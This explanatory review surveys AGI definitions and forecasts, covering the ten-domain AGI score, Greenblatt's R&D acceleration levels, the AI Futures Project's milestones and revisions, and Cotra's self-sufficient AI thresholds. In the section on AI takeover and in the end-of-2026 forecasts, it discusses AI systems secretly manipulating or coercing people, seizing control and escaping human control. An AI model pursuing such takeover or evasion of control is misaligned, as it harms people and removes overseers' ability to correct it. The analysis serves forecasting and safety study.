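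It is unclear how many points a workaround should earn. A chatbot that saves notes about a user and reads them the next day could pass some of the memory tasks as written. Hendrycks and colleagues say that looking things up in a database is no substitute for memory, so a strict grader might still give it zero. Burnell and colleagues, who prefer to test a system together with its built-in tools, would presumably count the notes. Aguilera Briones points out that it is also unclear whether a system only has to perform when prompted. The same model could therefore score several points higher with a different grader.

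Nobody seems to have published a ten-domain score for a 2026 model. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra would probably score higher than 57%, since it did well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. But GPT-5 was only 3 points short of a perfect score in reasoning, and those games are little evidence of whether Astra could remember a conversation from last week.

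### What the total conceals

A system with perfect scores in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage couldn't learn a new job, but its total of 90% would make it sound close to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that such a system would suffer from a form of "amnesia", and recommend reporting the ten separate scores as well as the total.

The total is an arithmetic mean, so a strong domain can make up for a weak one. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes using the *generalized mean* instead, which has a setting, *p*, for how much compensation to allow. For *n* domains with scores s₁ to sₙ, it is

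Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n]^(1/p)

With *p* = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the scores. With *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls further it approaches the lowest score. For a system with scores of 100 and 25 in two domains, these four measures give 62.5, 50, 40 and 25.

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, even if the other nine scores are perfect, which is why GPT-5's geometric mean is zero. Fourati reports 16% because he replaces zeros with a millionth so that the formula still works. That figure depends heavily on the replacement. He seems to have used a millionth on a scale from 0 to 1. A millionth on a scale from 0 to 100 would give about 10%, and replacing the zero with 1% would give about 39%.

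Fourati prefers a score that averages the results from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1, which avoids choosing a single *p*. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. In support, he notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, and that these results are closer to 24% than to the original total. This is weak evidence, since there is no particular reason for a score across ten domains to match the percentage of puzzles solved on one test.

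The geometric mean shows the effect of a bottleneck better. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from zero to 30%, its arithmetic mean would rise only from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise from zero to 54%. However, the geometric mean treats every domain as indispensable. A deaf physicist would score zero for auditory processing, so her geometric mean would also be zero, although nobody would doubt her general intelligence.

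The problem gets worse when Fourati applies geometric means within each domain. GPT-5 scored zero on rhythm, musical judgment and telling apart the sounds within words, so its auditory processing score falls from 60% to nearly zero, even though an AI could do almost any office job without a sense of rhythm.

All of these means give 100% only when every domain is at 100%, so the choice among them can't change when a system becomes AGI under the definition. It changes how close today's systems appear to be, and it affects the date only if a forecaster sets the threshold below 100%.

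### Forecasting the score

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the total rose by 30 points in 29 months. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach 100% in early 2029.

There is little reason to expect the score to keep rising as fast as it did between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Of the 43 points GPT-5 still lacked, 23 were in long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval and speed, where it had made no progress over GPT-4. Mathematics and reading and writing contributed 10 of the 30 points gained, but both are now at their maximum scores. If memory storage stays at zero, the total cannot exceed 90%.

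Projecting each domain's scores separately along a straight line doesn't solve the problem. Auditory processing would reach full marks in 2027 and working memory in 2032, while the three domains that made no progress would never do so. Two scores are too few to establish a trend, and a domain can stay at zero for years until somebody finds a method that works. A forecast for a domain needs some account of what is limiting its progress.

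Khoja and Hiscott sort the missing abilities by whether they need ordinary research and engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, or a "paradigm shift" like the one that produced today's language models. They think only long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough, and probably none of the domains needs a paradigm shift.

Their evidence for the other domains is mostly recent progress. On part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, compared with a human average of 88.9%. GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of questions on a factual test, but Anthropic's Claude models did so much less often, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem with known methods. There is weaker evidence that models will get better at judging whether events in a video are physically possible. The best models did only slightly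 better than chance, and Khoja and Hiscott expect improvement mainly because general progress tends to improve many abilities at once.

Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model with a total above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later, undated note on Khoja and Hiscott's article, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in this forecast. The threshold is easier to meet than the definition of AGI, because a system could reach 96% without any of the 4 points for associative memory, which includes remembering which name belongs to which face and sticking to a user's preferences over time.

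Khoja and Hiscott don't give a probability for each domain, but the overall forecast sets a minimum for each one. A system can't score above 95% without earning more than half of the points for memory storage. Anyone who sees a 50% chance of a total above 95% by the end of 2028 must therefore see at least a 50% chance that memory storage passes the halfway mark by then. A reader who puts that chance at 30% has to reject Khoja's date, regardless of her views on vision or speed.

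Two people who forecast only the total score could argue for a long time before discovering that they disagree about memory. Forecasting each of the ten domains separately would make such a disagreement easy to find.

### Objections to the definition

*a bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the definition "very broken" and the theory behind it, Cattell-Horn-Carroll, anthropocentric. The theory describes how people differ from one another. Factor analysis can't detect an ability that everybody has to the same degree, because that ability doesn't affect who scores higher. For example, almost any adult can return to an unfinished task after lunch, so this ability might not appear in the theory, but an AI could lack it.

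A test may also measure something different in a machine than in a person. Remembering a short list of digits takes effort for a person, but a chatbot usually still has the list in the text it is processing. A good result is therefore weaker evidence of the chatbot's general abilities than it would be of a person's.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. That is a good reason to start from a list of human abilities. They also test many narrow abilities directly, so that a system can't easily use one strength to hide the lack of another. But a system that passes the tests might still lack other abilities that usually accompany the tested ones in people.

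The comparison with people is also less precise than it looks. Aguilera Briones rates the definition highly for naming a well-educated adult as the benchmark and using population norms, but Burnell and colleagues include it among efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance. The second view seems stronger, since the published score tables contain no human results. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a total of 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested dimension, so most university graduates would presumably score lower. Their examples are in English and partly depend on culture, so a graduate from Japan would lose further points.

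In *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), Brett Reynolds objects to the equal weights because a system that scores 90% on speed earns 9 points toward AGI even if it can't retain anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that equal weights favor breadth and that other weights could be reasonable. Speed is an odd choice for a tenth of the score in any case. Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and a faster chip doesn't make a model better at reasoning. Without speed, GPT-5 would have scored 60%.

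Leaving out physical skills is more controversial. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a measure of generality that also draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory but includes a category for sensory and motor abilities, because the body is central to human thinking. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or moving parts. That aim is reasonable, but they don't follow it strictly. One of their speed tests measures how many circles a system can draw with a mouse in 20 seconds.

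They also leave out economic value, arguing that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. They therefore don't offer the score as a direct predictor of automation, and they define other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. One is "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. A labor ministry planning for mass unemployment would need a forecast of Replacement AI, which the ten-domain score doesn't provide.

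## Milestones in the automation of AI research

Some forecasters now ask when AI will take over the research and engineering that companies use to improve their AI systems (AI R&D), instead of when it will match people at everything. A system could do this work and still do badly in several of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues score.

Forecasters single out AI research because, as Cotra argued when she lowered her bar for transformative AI, AI that speeds up this research may bring forward everything else. Those who expect a strong effect can date the automation of AI research first and work out later events from there, while the milestone matters less to those who expect a weak one. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that separated the size of the effect from the date of automation. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated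 how likely a more than threefold acceleration would be *if* AI matched top human researchers at various AI R&D tasks by 2027.

The automation of AI research is also worth watching for practical reasons. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Participants worried that people would understand and control less of the research and have less time to react to new abilities. Much of the acceleration could also happen inside companies before outsiders saw any effect.

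### Faster labor and faster progress

In December 2024, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed ranking AI systems by how much they accelerate the labor in AI R&D. A "3x AI", for example, helps a company make more powerful AI as much as having its employees work three times faster would.

The company may spend as much on running the AI as it spends on salaries. Without this limit, a model that needed very expensive computing power to fix one bug would rank as high as a model that fixed it for a few dollars. The company also gets a reasonable time to adapt, such as six months, and is compared with a company that has only the AI systems publicly available in January 2023. Greenblatt leaves out hardware research for simplicity.

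Making labor five times faster doesn't make progress five times faster, because research also needs computing power. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six of them human work and four of them waiting for experiments to run. If the work goes five times faster, it takes 1.2 weeks and the whole project takes 5.2, so progress is not quite twice as fast. Infinitely fast employees would still wait four weeks. The example is somewhat too pessimistic, because real researchers would adapt, for instance by putting more thought into experiments that need less computing power. One estimate in the discussion of Greenblatt's proposal was that doubling labor would make progress about 1.5 times as fast, with smaller gains from each further doubling.

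Greenblatt measures labor anyway because he wants to describe the AI system, and people who agree about what a system can do may disagree about how much a limited supply of chips slows research.

His scale runs upward through the multipliers to *top-human-expert-dominating AI*, or TED-AI, at which point human cognitive labor is obsolete. A TED-AI beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task that can be done remotely, works at least twice as fast, and costs no more than five times as much. Greenblatt originally required it to cost half as much as the experts, but dropped that condition when he noticed that the arrival of TED-AI could make it fail, by pushing wages down and the price of computing up until employers hardly cared which they used. He places "very generally superhuman" AI above TED-AI, but thinks it is hard to say much about it. He later wished he had added a level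 for AI that can fully automate AI R&D. That level would probably be somewhat below TED-AI, since TED-AI also has to overcome weaknesses in areas such as vision.

One commenter objected that the measure fails when AI does kinds of work that people never did. Companies train reasoning models partly on data that other AI systems generate or grade. If employees working at double speed couldn't have built those models without such help, then an unremarkable older model already accelerated labor more than twofold, which Greenblatt clearly didn't mean. He replied that he counts only work that employees would otherwise do or typically do. The commenter pointed out that the measure would then miss an AI that is mediocre at ordinary research tasks but so good at mass-producing training environments that it causes very rapid progress.

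A real example of this came up at the CSET workshop, where an employee of a leading AI company described using internal tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made himself. One suggestion in the discussion was to count a system as reaching a level if it either speeds up ordinary labor twofold or makes overall progress more than 1.5 times as fast. That would include the missing cases, but it would also bring back the dependence on chips that Greenblatt wanted to avoid.

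### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its forecasts now use four milestones:

- *Automated coder*: a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
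- *Superhuman AI researcher*: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
- *TED-AI*: AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- *Superintelligence*: AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The first two milestones compare AI without people to people without AI, so AI can reach them while people are still useful. A company with an automated coder might still keep its engineers, because the two together did better than either alone. The project's shorthand, "full automation of coding", makes the coding milestone sound a little harder than it is.

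The project's short definition of TED-AI also omits Greenblatt's conditions on speed and cost. A system that matched the best experts but worked slowly and cost a hundred times as much would meet the project's short definition but not Greenblatt's.

### From one date to the next

The project's model simulates a loop. Human engineers and AI agents together write the code for experiments, and how much a company learns from the experiments depends on *research taste*, the skill of choosing good ones. Better methods and more chips raise effective compute, which makes the AI better at coding and research in the next round. The model runs this simulation many times with different assumptions.

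The forecasters date the automated coder by estimating how much effective compute it would take and finding when their simulations reach that amount. In the simulations, the automated coder then speeds up research, the AI's research taste improves until the AI counts as a superhuman researcher, and the faster research leads to TED-AI and superintelligence. Each date therefore depends on the one before, as in Davidson's model of the economy. In April 2026, the forecasters moved the automated coder about a year and a half earlier, and their medians for TED-AI moved by about the same amount.

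The forecasters don't always accept the model's results. One of them, Brendan Halstead, gives more weight to simulations in which the automated coder arrives when he expects it. In a quarter of them he also requires at least six months between that milestone and TED-AI, in case real research has delays that the model leaves out.

At first the project estimated the compute for an automated coder from METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. But nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added estimates based on AI companies' revenue and on *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. In its simplest form, the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals:

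months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at the milestone − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. With this method, the date depends more on the estimate of current uplift than on the exact uplift required. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the full model's median figure, delays the date by less than four months, while starting from an uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 delays it by almost a year. The 1.2 figure is the top of the range in a METR study of developers, which METR thought was biased downward. An Anthropic staff survey in April had averaged 4.

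A reader of the AI Futures Project's August update raised the more basic problem that AI could make engineers far more productive without being able to replace them. If AI instantly did 95% of the coding and people had to do the remaining 5%, engineers would be 20 times as productive, but a company would not fire them because AI alone couldn't finish anything. High productivity uplift is good evidence for an automated coder only if the last few percent of the work is not much harder to automate than the rest.

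The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is a fairly weak reason for confidence because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored inputs that confirmed their views.

### Misreading the December 2025 revision

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) introduced the AI Futures Project's current model, which put full coding automation three to five years later than the models behind *AI 2027* had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Press reports and readers took this to mean that the forecasters had moved their prediction from 2027 to the early 2030s. One reader, in a comment to the project, called it a four-year delay, from 2027 to 2031, and wrote that he trusted the forecasters less because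 of it.

Kokotajlo told a reader that when *AI 2027* was published, his median was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

A scenario can also be set in the most likely year rather than the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 18% chance of happening in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029, 9% in 2030, and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. She could publish a scenario set in 2027 and later report a median of 2030 without having changed her forecast.

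The "three to five years" was the difference between two models' forecasts, and the forecasters had never fully believed the earlier model. In April 2025, Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder, was already 2030, later than the models' estimates. After the December revision, his median for the automated coder was early 2032, so his own forecast for coding had moved later by about two years.

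Readers who compared dates for different milestones overestimated how much the forecasts behind *AI 2027* had changed. A clarification published in January 2026 describes the changes since the scenario's release. Lifland reports that his median for TED-AI was 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 in January 2026. Comparing the 2035 median with the scenario's 2027 date for coding automation suggests a delay of eight years, but his median for TED-AI had moved by four.

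The readers were right that the forecasts had moved later. Naming a scenario after a year encourages people to treat the year as a prediction, and so do the project's own headlines. Its November 2026 update announced that the intelligence explosion looked set to happen in 2027 "after all".

### The revisions of 2026

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland again moved their median forecasts for the automated coder earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measure, and new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland his to 4.5.

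After seeing how capable Claude Opus 4.6 was, Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an automated coder. He had thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human three years, and he reduced this to one year.

The project doesn't say how much of his revision came from this change, but a rough estimate is possible. Going from a time horizon of one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, which is about six months at his new doubling time and nearly nine at his old one. His median moved by roughly a year and a half, so the lower requirement accounts for a third to a half of the revision if the time horizon grows exponentially. It accounts for less if the doublings get quicker, as they tend to in the model. Lifland's median moved about as far with no reported change in his requirement, which also suggests that faster progress was the main cause.

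The definition of the automated coder stayed the same, but Kokotajlo changed his mind about which test result would show that a system met it. Someone who saw only the two dates couldn't tell whether the date changed for this reason or because of news about the pace of AI.

Such judgments may also explain much of the difference between the two forecasters. In the December version of the model, Lifland's requirement was 125 years, as a reader's exchange with the AI Futures Project confirms. Going from three years to 125 takes 5.4 doublings, or about two and a half years at the doubling time they then used, and their medians were a little over two years apart. Accelerating growth would shrink this effect too, but two people who agree on an exact definition can evidently still differ widely on what meeting it requires.

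The August update moved the dates only slightly earlier, but it also made them all conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, the project's documentation had implied that its forecasts allowed for government intervention and other deliberate slowdowns, while some forecasters had assumed there would be none. If governments or companies do slow AI down, the milestones could arrive much later without proving the updated forecasts wrong.

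The headline milestone also changed in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo's August forecast had given the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so that date moved earlier by about a year. His mid-2028 median was for the automated coder, an easier milestone, and comparing it with the November forecast would wrongly suggest that the harder milestone comes first.

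The main reason was a METR report estimating that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, for the reason Greenblatt gave for separating labor from progress. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, their model had estimated less than a 4% chance of such an acceleration by November.

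They then discarded the simulations that didn't match METR's estimate. The remaining ones gave a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The model had assigned a very low probability to the best-fitting simulations, so the model itself may be wrong, though they say they reached no firm conclusion about where. They also published in a hurry and warned of possible errors.

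Others have drawn more cautious conclusions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites internal OpenAI data. The length of real research tasks that AI completed there 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Real research often lacks the clear success criteria of test tasks, so his evidence is probably more relevant to the milestones than test results are, but it covers only a few months at one company.

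### How to tell when a milestone has arrived

The definition of an automated coder depends on a company's preference, which the company might not reveal or even know. No company is likely to fire all its engineers to find out whether it has an automated coder, so observers need indirect evidence.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Most of its authors work at GovAI, an AI governance research group. One metric is close to the milestones' wording. Researchers would give the same AI R&D tasks to teams of people, to AI systems alone, and to people working with AI. If AI alone did better than people alone, that would be direct evidence for the preference that defines an automated coder or a superhuman researcher. Comparing AI alone with people working with AI would show whether people still added anything. Such experiments are expensive, and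 the result depends on which tasks the researchers choose and how skilled the people are.

Most ordinary benchmarks of AI R&D test software engineering. Toner and colleagues rank the work of AI R&D in levels, from engineering at the bottom, through conducting experiments and coming up with ideas, to strategy and leadership at the top. The automated coder belongs mainly at the lowest level, while a superhuman researcher has to reach the highest. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels and expect little data on them until shortly before full automation, so the best available warning may be how quickly AI moves from one level to the next. Ajeya Cotra's milestones divide this progression more finely, which would give observers more steps to time.

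Other metrics come from inside the companies:

- how researchers divide their time, and how productive they say AI makes them;
- how many researchers a company employs;
- what share of R&D spending goes to computing instead of people;
- which actions AI systems may take without human approval.

Each metric can mislead when used alone. The share of spending that goes to computing could rise because chips became more expensive. Staff numbers could stay the same long after AI had taken over the work, since companies may sideline researchers before they stop hiring them. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the metrics together. A fall in hiring would be stronger evidence of automation if staff also reported large productivity gains and AI systems were allowed to launch experiments by themselves.

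Companies also control most of this information. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic preparing the November report, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it considered proprietary. Outsiders could not check the published estimate of a twofold acceleration. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the more sensitive metrics confidentially to governments, with perhaps only industry-wide totals made public.

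Better data might not settle the argument. Toner and colleagues found that the workshop's optimists and skeptics could both explain away inconvenient evidence. People who expect an explosion think the next model will overcome any obstacle, while those who expect a plateau reply that companies automate the easy tasks first, so rapid progress only means they reach the hard ones sooner. People may also keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, in which case research could become very fast and still need them. All of these views predict that AI will do more of today's research tasks, which is what most of the metrics track.

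The step from a superhuman researcher to TED-AI is even harder to judge from such evidence. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's report concerns only the automation of AI research. Someone who expects AI to stall after that point for lack of data from other fields has no reason to change their mind when AI research speeds up. Toner and colleagues suggest more direct evidence, such as whether AI systems are learning unfamiliar tasks from less data as AI research becomes more automated.

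## Ajeya Cotra's self-sufficient AI and six automation milestones

Ajeya Cotra, who in 2020 forecast when transformative AI would arrive by estimating the computing power needed to train it, now works at METR and tries not to use the term AGI. Around the end of 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed because the model couldn't do some useful mental work, such as running a vending machine at a profit, but she didn't find the argument very interesting. AI systems are already fairly general and fairly intelligent, so people can easily loosen the definition of AGI until current systems meet it.

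In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed a target clearly distinct from present-day chatbots. She defined self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems and its supporting physical infrastructure that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if all humans suddenly died. Later that year, she used the same thought experiment to divide automation into six milestones.

### What the AI population would have to do

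The AI systems would first have to keep themselves running. With hardware like today's, they would need swarms of robots to repair and eventually replace the power plants and data centers.

Growth would be harder. At first, the AI systems could run more copies of themselves on the same chips by making their software more efficient, but those gains would run out. They would then have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centers and power plants. Over a longer period, they would have to replace scarce materials, cope with pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra concludes that they would need to discover new science. She thinks they would also train more capable successors, but does not require this because she wants a minimal threshold.

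An AI population that had too few robots when people died could still meet the definition if it managed to build more before the power failed, so anyone applying the definition would have to guess how well the AI could improvise. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI and robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs along the supply chain, and nobody knows how replaceable those people are.

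### Why the target depends on deployment

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had suggested a similar definition of AGI in 2025. Cotra's target depends on deployment as well as capability. If AI could maintain power plants through robots but people were still doing that work, the AI population might not survive without them.

Cotra considers this an advantage. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate their work as soon as AI can do it, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the industry by more than a couple of years. The industry is lightly regulated and open to new technology, and an AI company could take over the work of a supplier that moved too slowly. Anyone who expects a much longer delay disagrees with her on an important point, and she wants forecasts to reveal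 that disagreement.

Two forecasters can give the same date but disagree about when capable AI will arrive and how long its rollout will take. One might say 2036 because she expects capable AI in 2034 and a two-year rollout, while another might say 2036 because he expects capable AI in 2028 and an eight-year rollout. Readers could see this disagreement only if both also gave a date for the capability.

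The two stages may also be hard to separate. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told Cotra that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing actual tasks inside real organizations. If he is right, AI that has never worked in a chip factory may be unable to run one, and slow deployment would delay the capability too.

### The connection to AI takeover

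Cotra chose the target because she studies whether AI systems could take over the world. An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself, so any AI with the goal of surviving would have to become self-sufficient first.

AI could be dangerous before it is self-sufficient. It might take control while still relying on people for physical work, or manipulate and coerce people into building what it needed, perhaps in secret. Cotra therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before introducing safeguards. The concept can still help with nearer risks, because an AI that tried to take over this year would probably try to become less dependent on people, and observers could watch for that. She considered forecasting AI's ability to take over instead, but found it too unclear what would count as a takeover.

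### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

If people stopped farming tomorrow, the harvest would fall to zero, because the tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle. In a post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that removing the people has always cost every major sector 100% of its output. She defines three thresholds by how that loss shrinks:

- *Adequacy*: machines alone can produce something, however little.
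- *Parity*: removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people.
- *Supremacy*: removing the people would increase output.

Chess has already passed the last threshold. A human partner makes a chess computer play worse unless they defer to it on every move, and even then the partner costs money without improving the play.

Invented figures for an AI research laboratory show how the thresholds relate. The output of people and AI working together is set to 100 at each stage.

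| Stage | AI alone | People alone | Effect of removing people | Effect of removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 70 | −100% | −30% |
| Adequacy | 2 | 55 | −98% | −45% |
| Parity | 41 | 40 | −59% | −60% |
| Progress slowed by less than 25% | 76 | 15 | −24% | −85% |
| Supremacy | 101 | 5 | +1% | −95% |

The two losses don't have to add up to 100%, since people and machines make each other more productive. Modern farms would lose well over 90% of their yield without machines and all of it without people.

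The fourth row is Cotra's earlier definition of full automation of AI R&D. It requires that the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. She calls the percentage arbitrary and places this milestone somewhat beyond parity, as in the table.

That order isn't guaranteed. Suppose AI alone would produce 76% of what AI and people produce together, and people alone would produce 80%. Firing the people would reduce output by 24% and removing the AI would reduce it by only 20%, so the company would meet the 25% definition before it reached parity. This could happen if a shortage of chips limited progress so much that either workforce could do most of what both did together. In *Hurtling through 2026*, her August review of her forecasts, Cotra treats the two milestones as arriving at about the same time.

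Parity also gets easier to reach as AI becomes more helpful. If using AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, people alone would achieve about 59% of the current pace, and AI alone would have to beat that. If using AI makes progress five times as fast, AI alone would have to beat only 20%. The automated coder, as the AI Futures Project defines it, is essentially parity for software engineering, so it also gets easier to reach as AI becomes more helpful.

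### Why adequacy could pass unnoticed

Cotra thinks if AI agents replaced all the people in AI research today, the agents would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She isn't certain, because agents can already run for a long time, give instructions to other agents and leave them notes. Tens of thousands of them might advance the field a little over several years while writing huge amounts of terrible code. No company would hand over its research to find out, since even if the agents kept advancing the field, the company would lose nearly all the progress it would otherwise have made.

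Evidence that AI helps researchers doesn't settle the question of adequacy, and neither does METR's report on the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic. The doubling is evidence about the last column of the table, while adequacy depends on the column before it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that human researchers remained in control at Anthropic. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports that METR also cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training.

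In a comment on the report, included in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra said Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. A company could presumably cross that threshold while its researchers were still indispensable.

A company could test for adequacy on a small scale by giving agents a fixed supply of chips and leaving them to run a minor research program for several months. Getting stuck in the third week would be fairly good evidence that they couldn't run the whole laboratory, though success wouldn't prove that they could.

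### Dates for the six milestones

Cotra applies the three thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, the factories and equipment that make them, and power plants. She expects these two sectors to determine the pace of all the others.

Cotra expects research adequacy within a couple of years and wouldn't be totally shocked if it had already happened. Research parity might take another couple of years. Millions of AI researchers would then in effect be working on AI instead of thousands of people, and she thinks this could lead to research supremacy within another year. Counting "a couple" as two years from mid-2026 gives about 2028 for adequacy, 2030 for parity and 2031 for supremacy.

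The AI from this process could probably learn new skills, including robotics, mining and chipmaking, from far less data than current systems need. Cotra thinks reaching the three production milestones would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots. Production supremacy would require such a wide range of skills that, once AI reaches it, she expects people would hinder work toward any physical goal with a measurable result, such as launching a rocket or mining ore. Countries would depend on fully automated militaries, and AI could easily take over the world if it wanted to.

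Self-sufficient AI comes well before production supremacy, but it requires more than production adequacy. Suppose AI alone could make 10,000 chips a year while 50,000 wore out. This would meet the bar for production adequacy, because output was above zero, but the AI population would shrink. AI becomes self-sufficient only when it can replace its hardware faster than the hardware fails.

Cotra claims that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition "can easily double or triple" the median forecast. Her own intervals between milestones roughly support this. If research adequacy is two years away, parity is four years away and supremacy five, so the choice of milestone multiplies the wait by up to two and a half. With the same intervals, someone who expected adequacy in 40 years would expect parity in 42 and supremacy in 43, a small proportional change. The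 multiple is large in the first case mainly because adequacy is so close, since the gap between adequacy and supremacy is about three years in both.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

In January 2026, Cotra gave probabilities for four extreme events by the end of the year:

| Event by December 31, 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Near-full automation of AI R&D (progress slowed by less than 25%) | 10% |
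| TED-AI, which beats the top human expert in every field | 5% |
| Self-sufficient AI | 2.5% |
| Unrecoverable loss of control | 0.5% |

Cotra uses "loss of control" to mean that AI systems operate outside the control of any human or organization, and that even a highly coordinated effort by the US military couldn't stop them.

In her main route to TED-AI, companies would automate AI R&D around the middle of the year, and AI would then improve very rapidly. In her main route to self-sufficiency, AI near the TED-AI level would quickly work out how to run industry with the roughly 10,000 humanoid robots that manufacturers were producing, or with other machines. If these were the only routes, her numbers would imply a 50% chance that automated research led to TED-AI before the year ended, and a 50% chance that TED-AI, if it arrived, led to self-sufficiency in the same period. The second figure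 is startling, because AI would have only months to reorganize physical industry. The small probabilities behind these figures are rough, but she evidently doesn't think a shortage of robots would delay a sufficiently intelligent AI for long.

Other forecasters, including some who generally expected faster progress than she did, told her that 10% for automated research seemed a bit high. By March, 10% felt about right to her again. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra explains that she had predicted a METR time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February.

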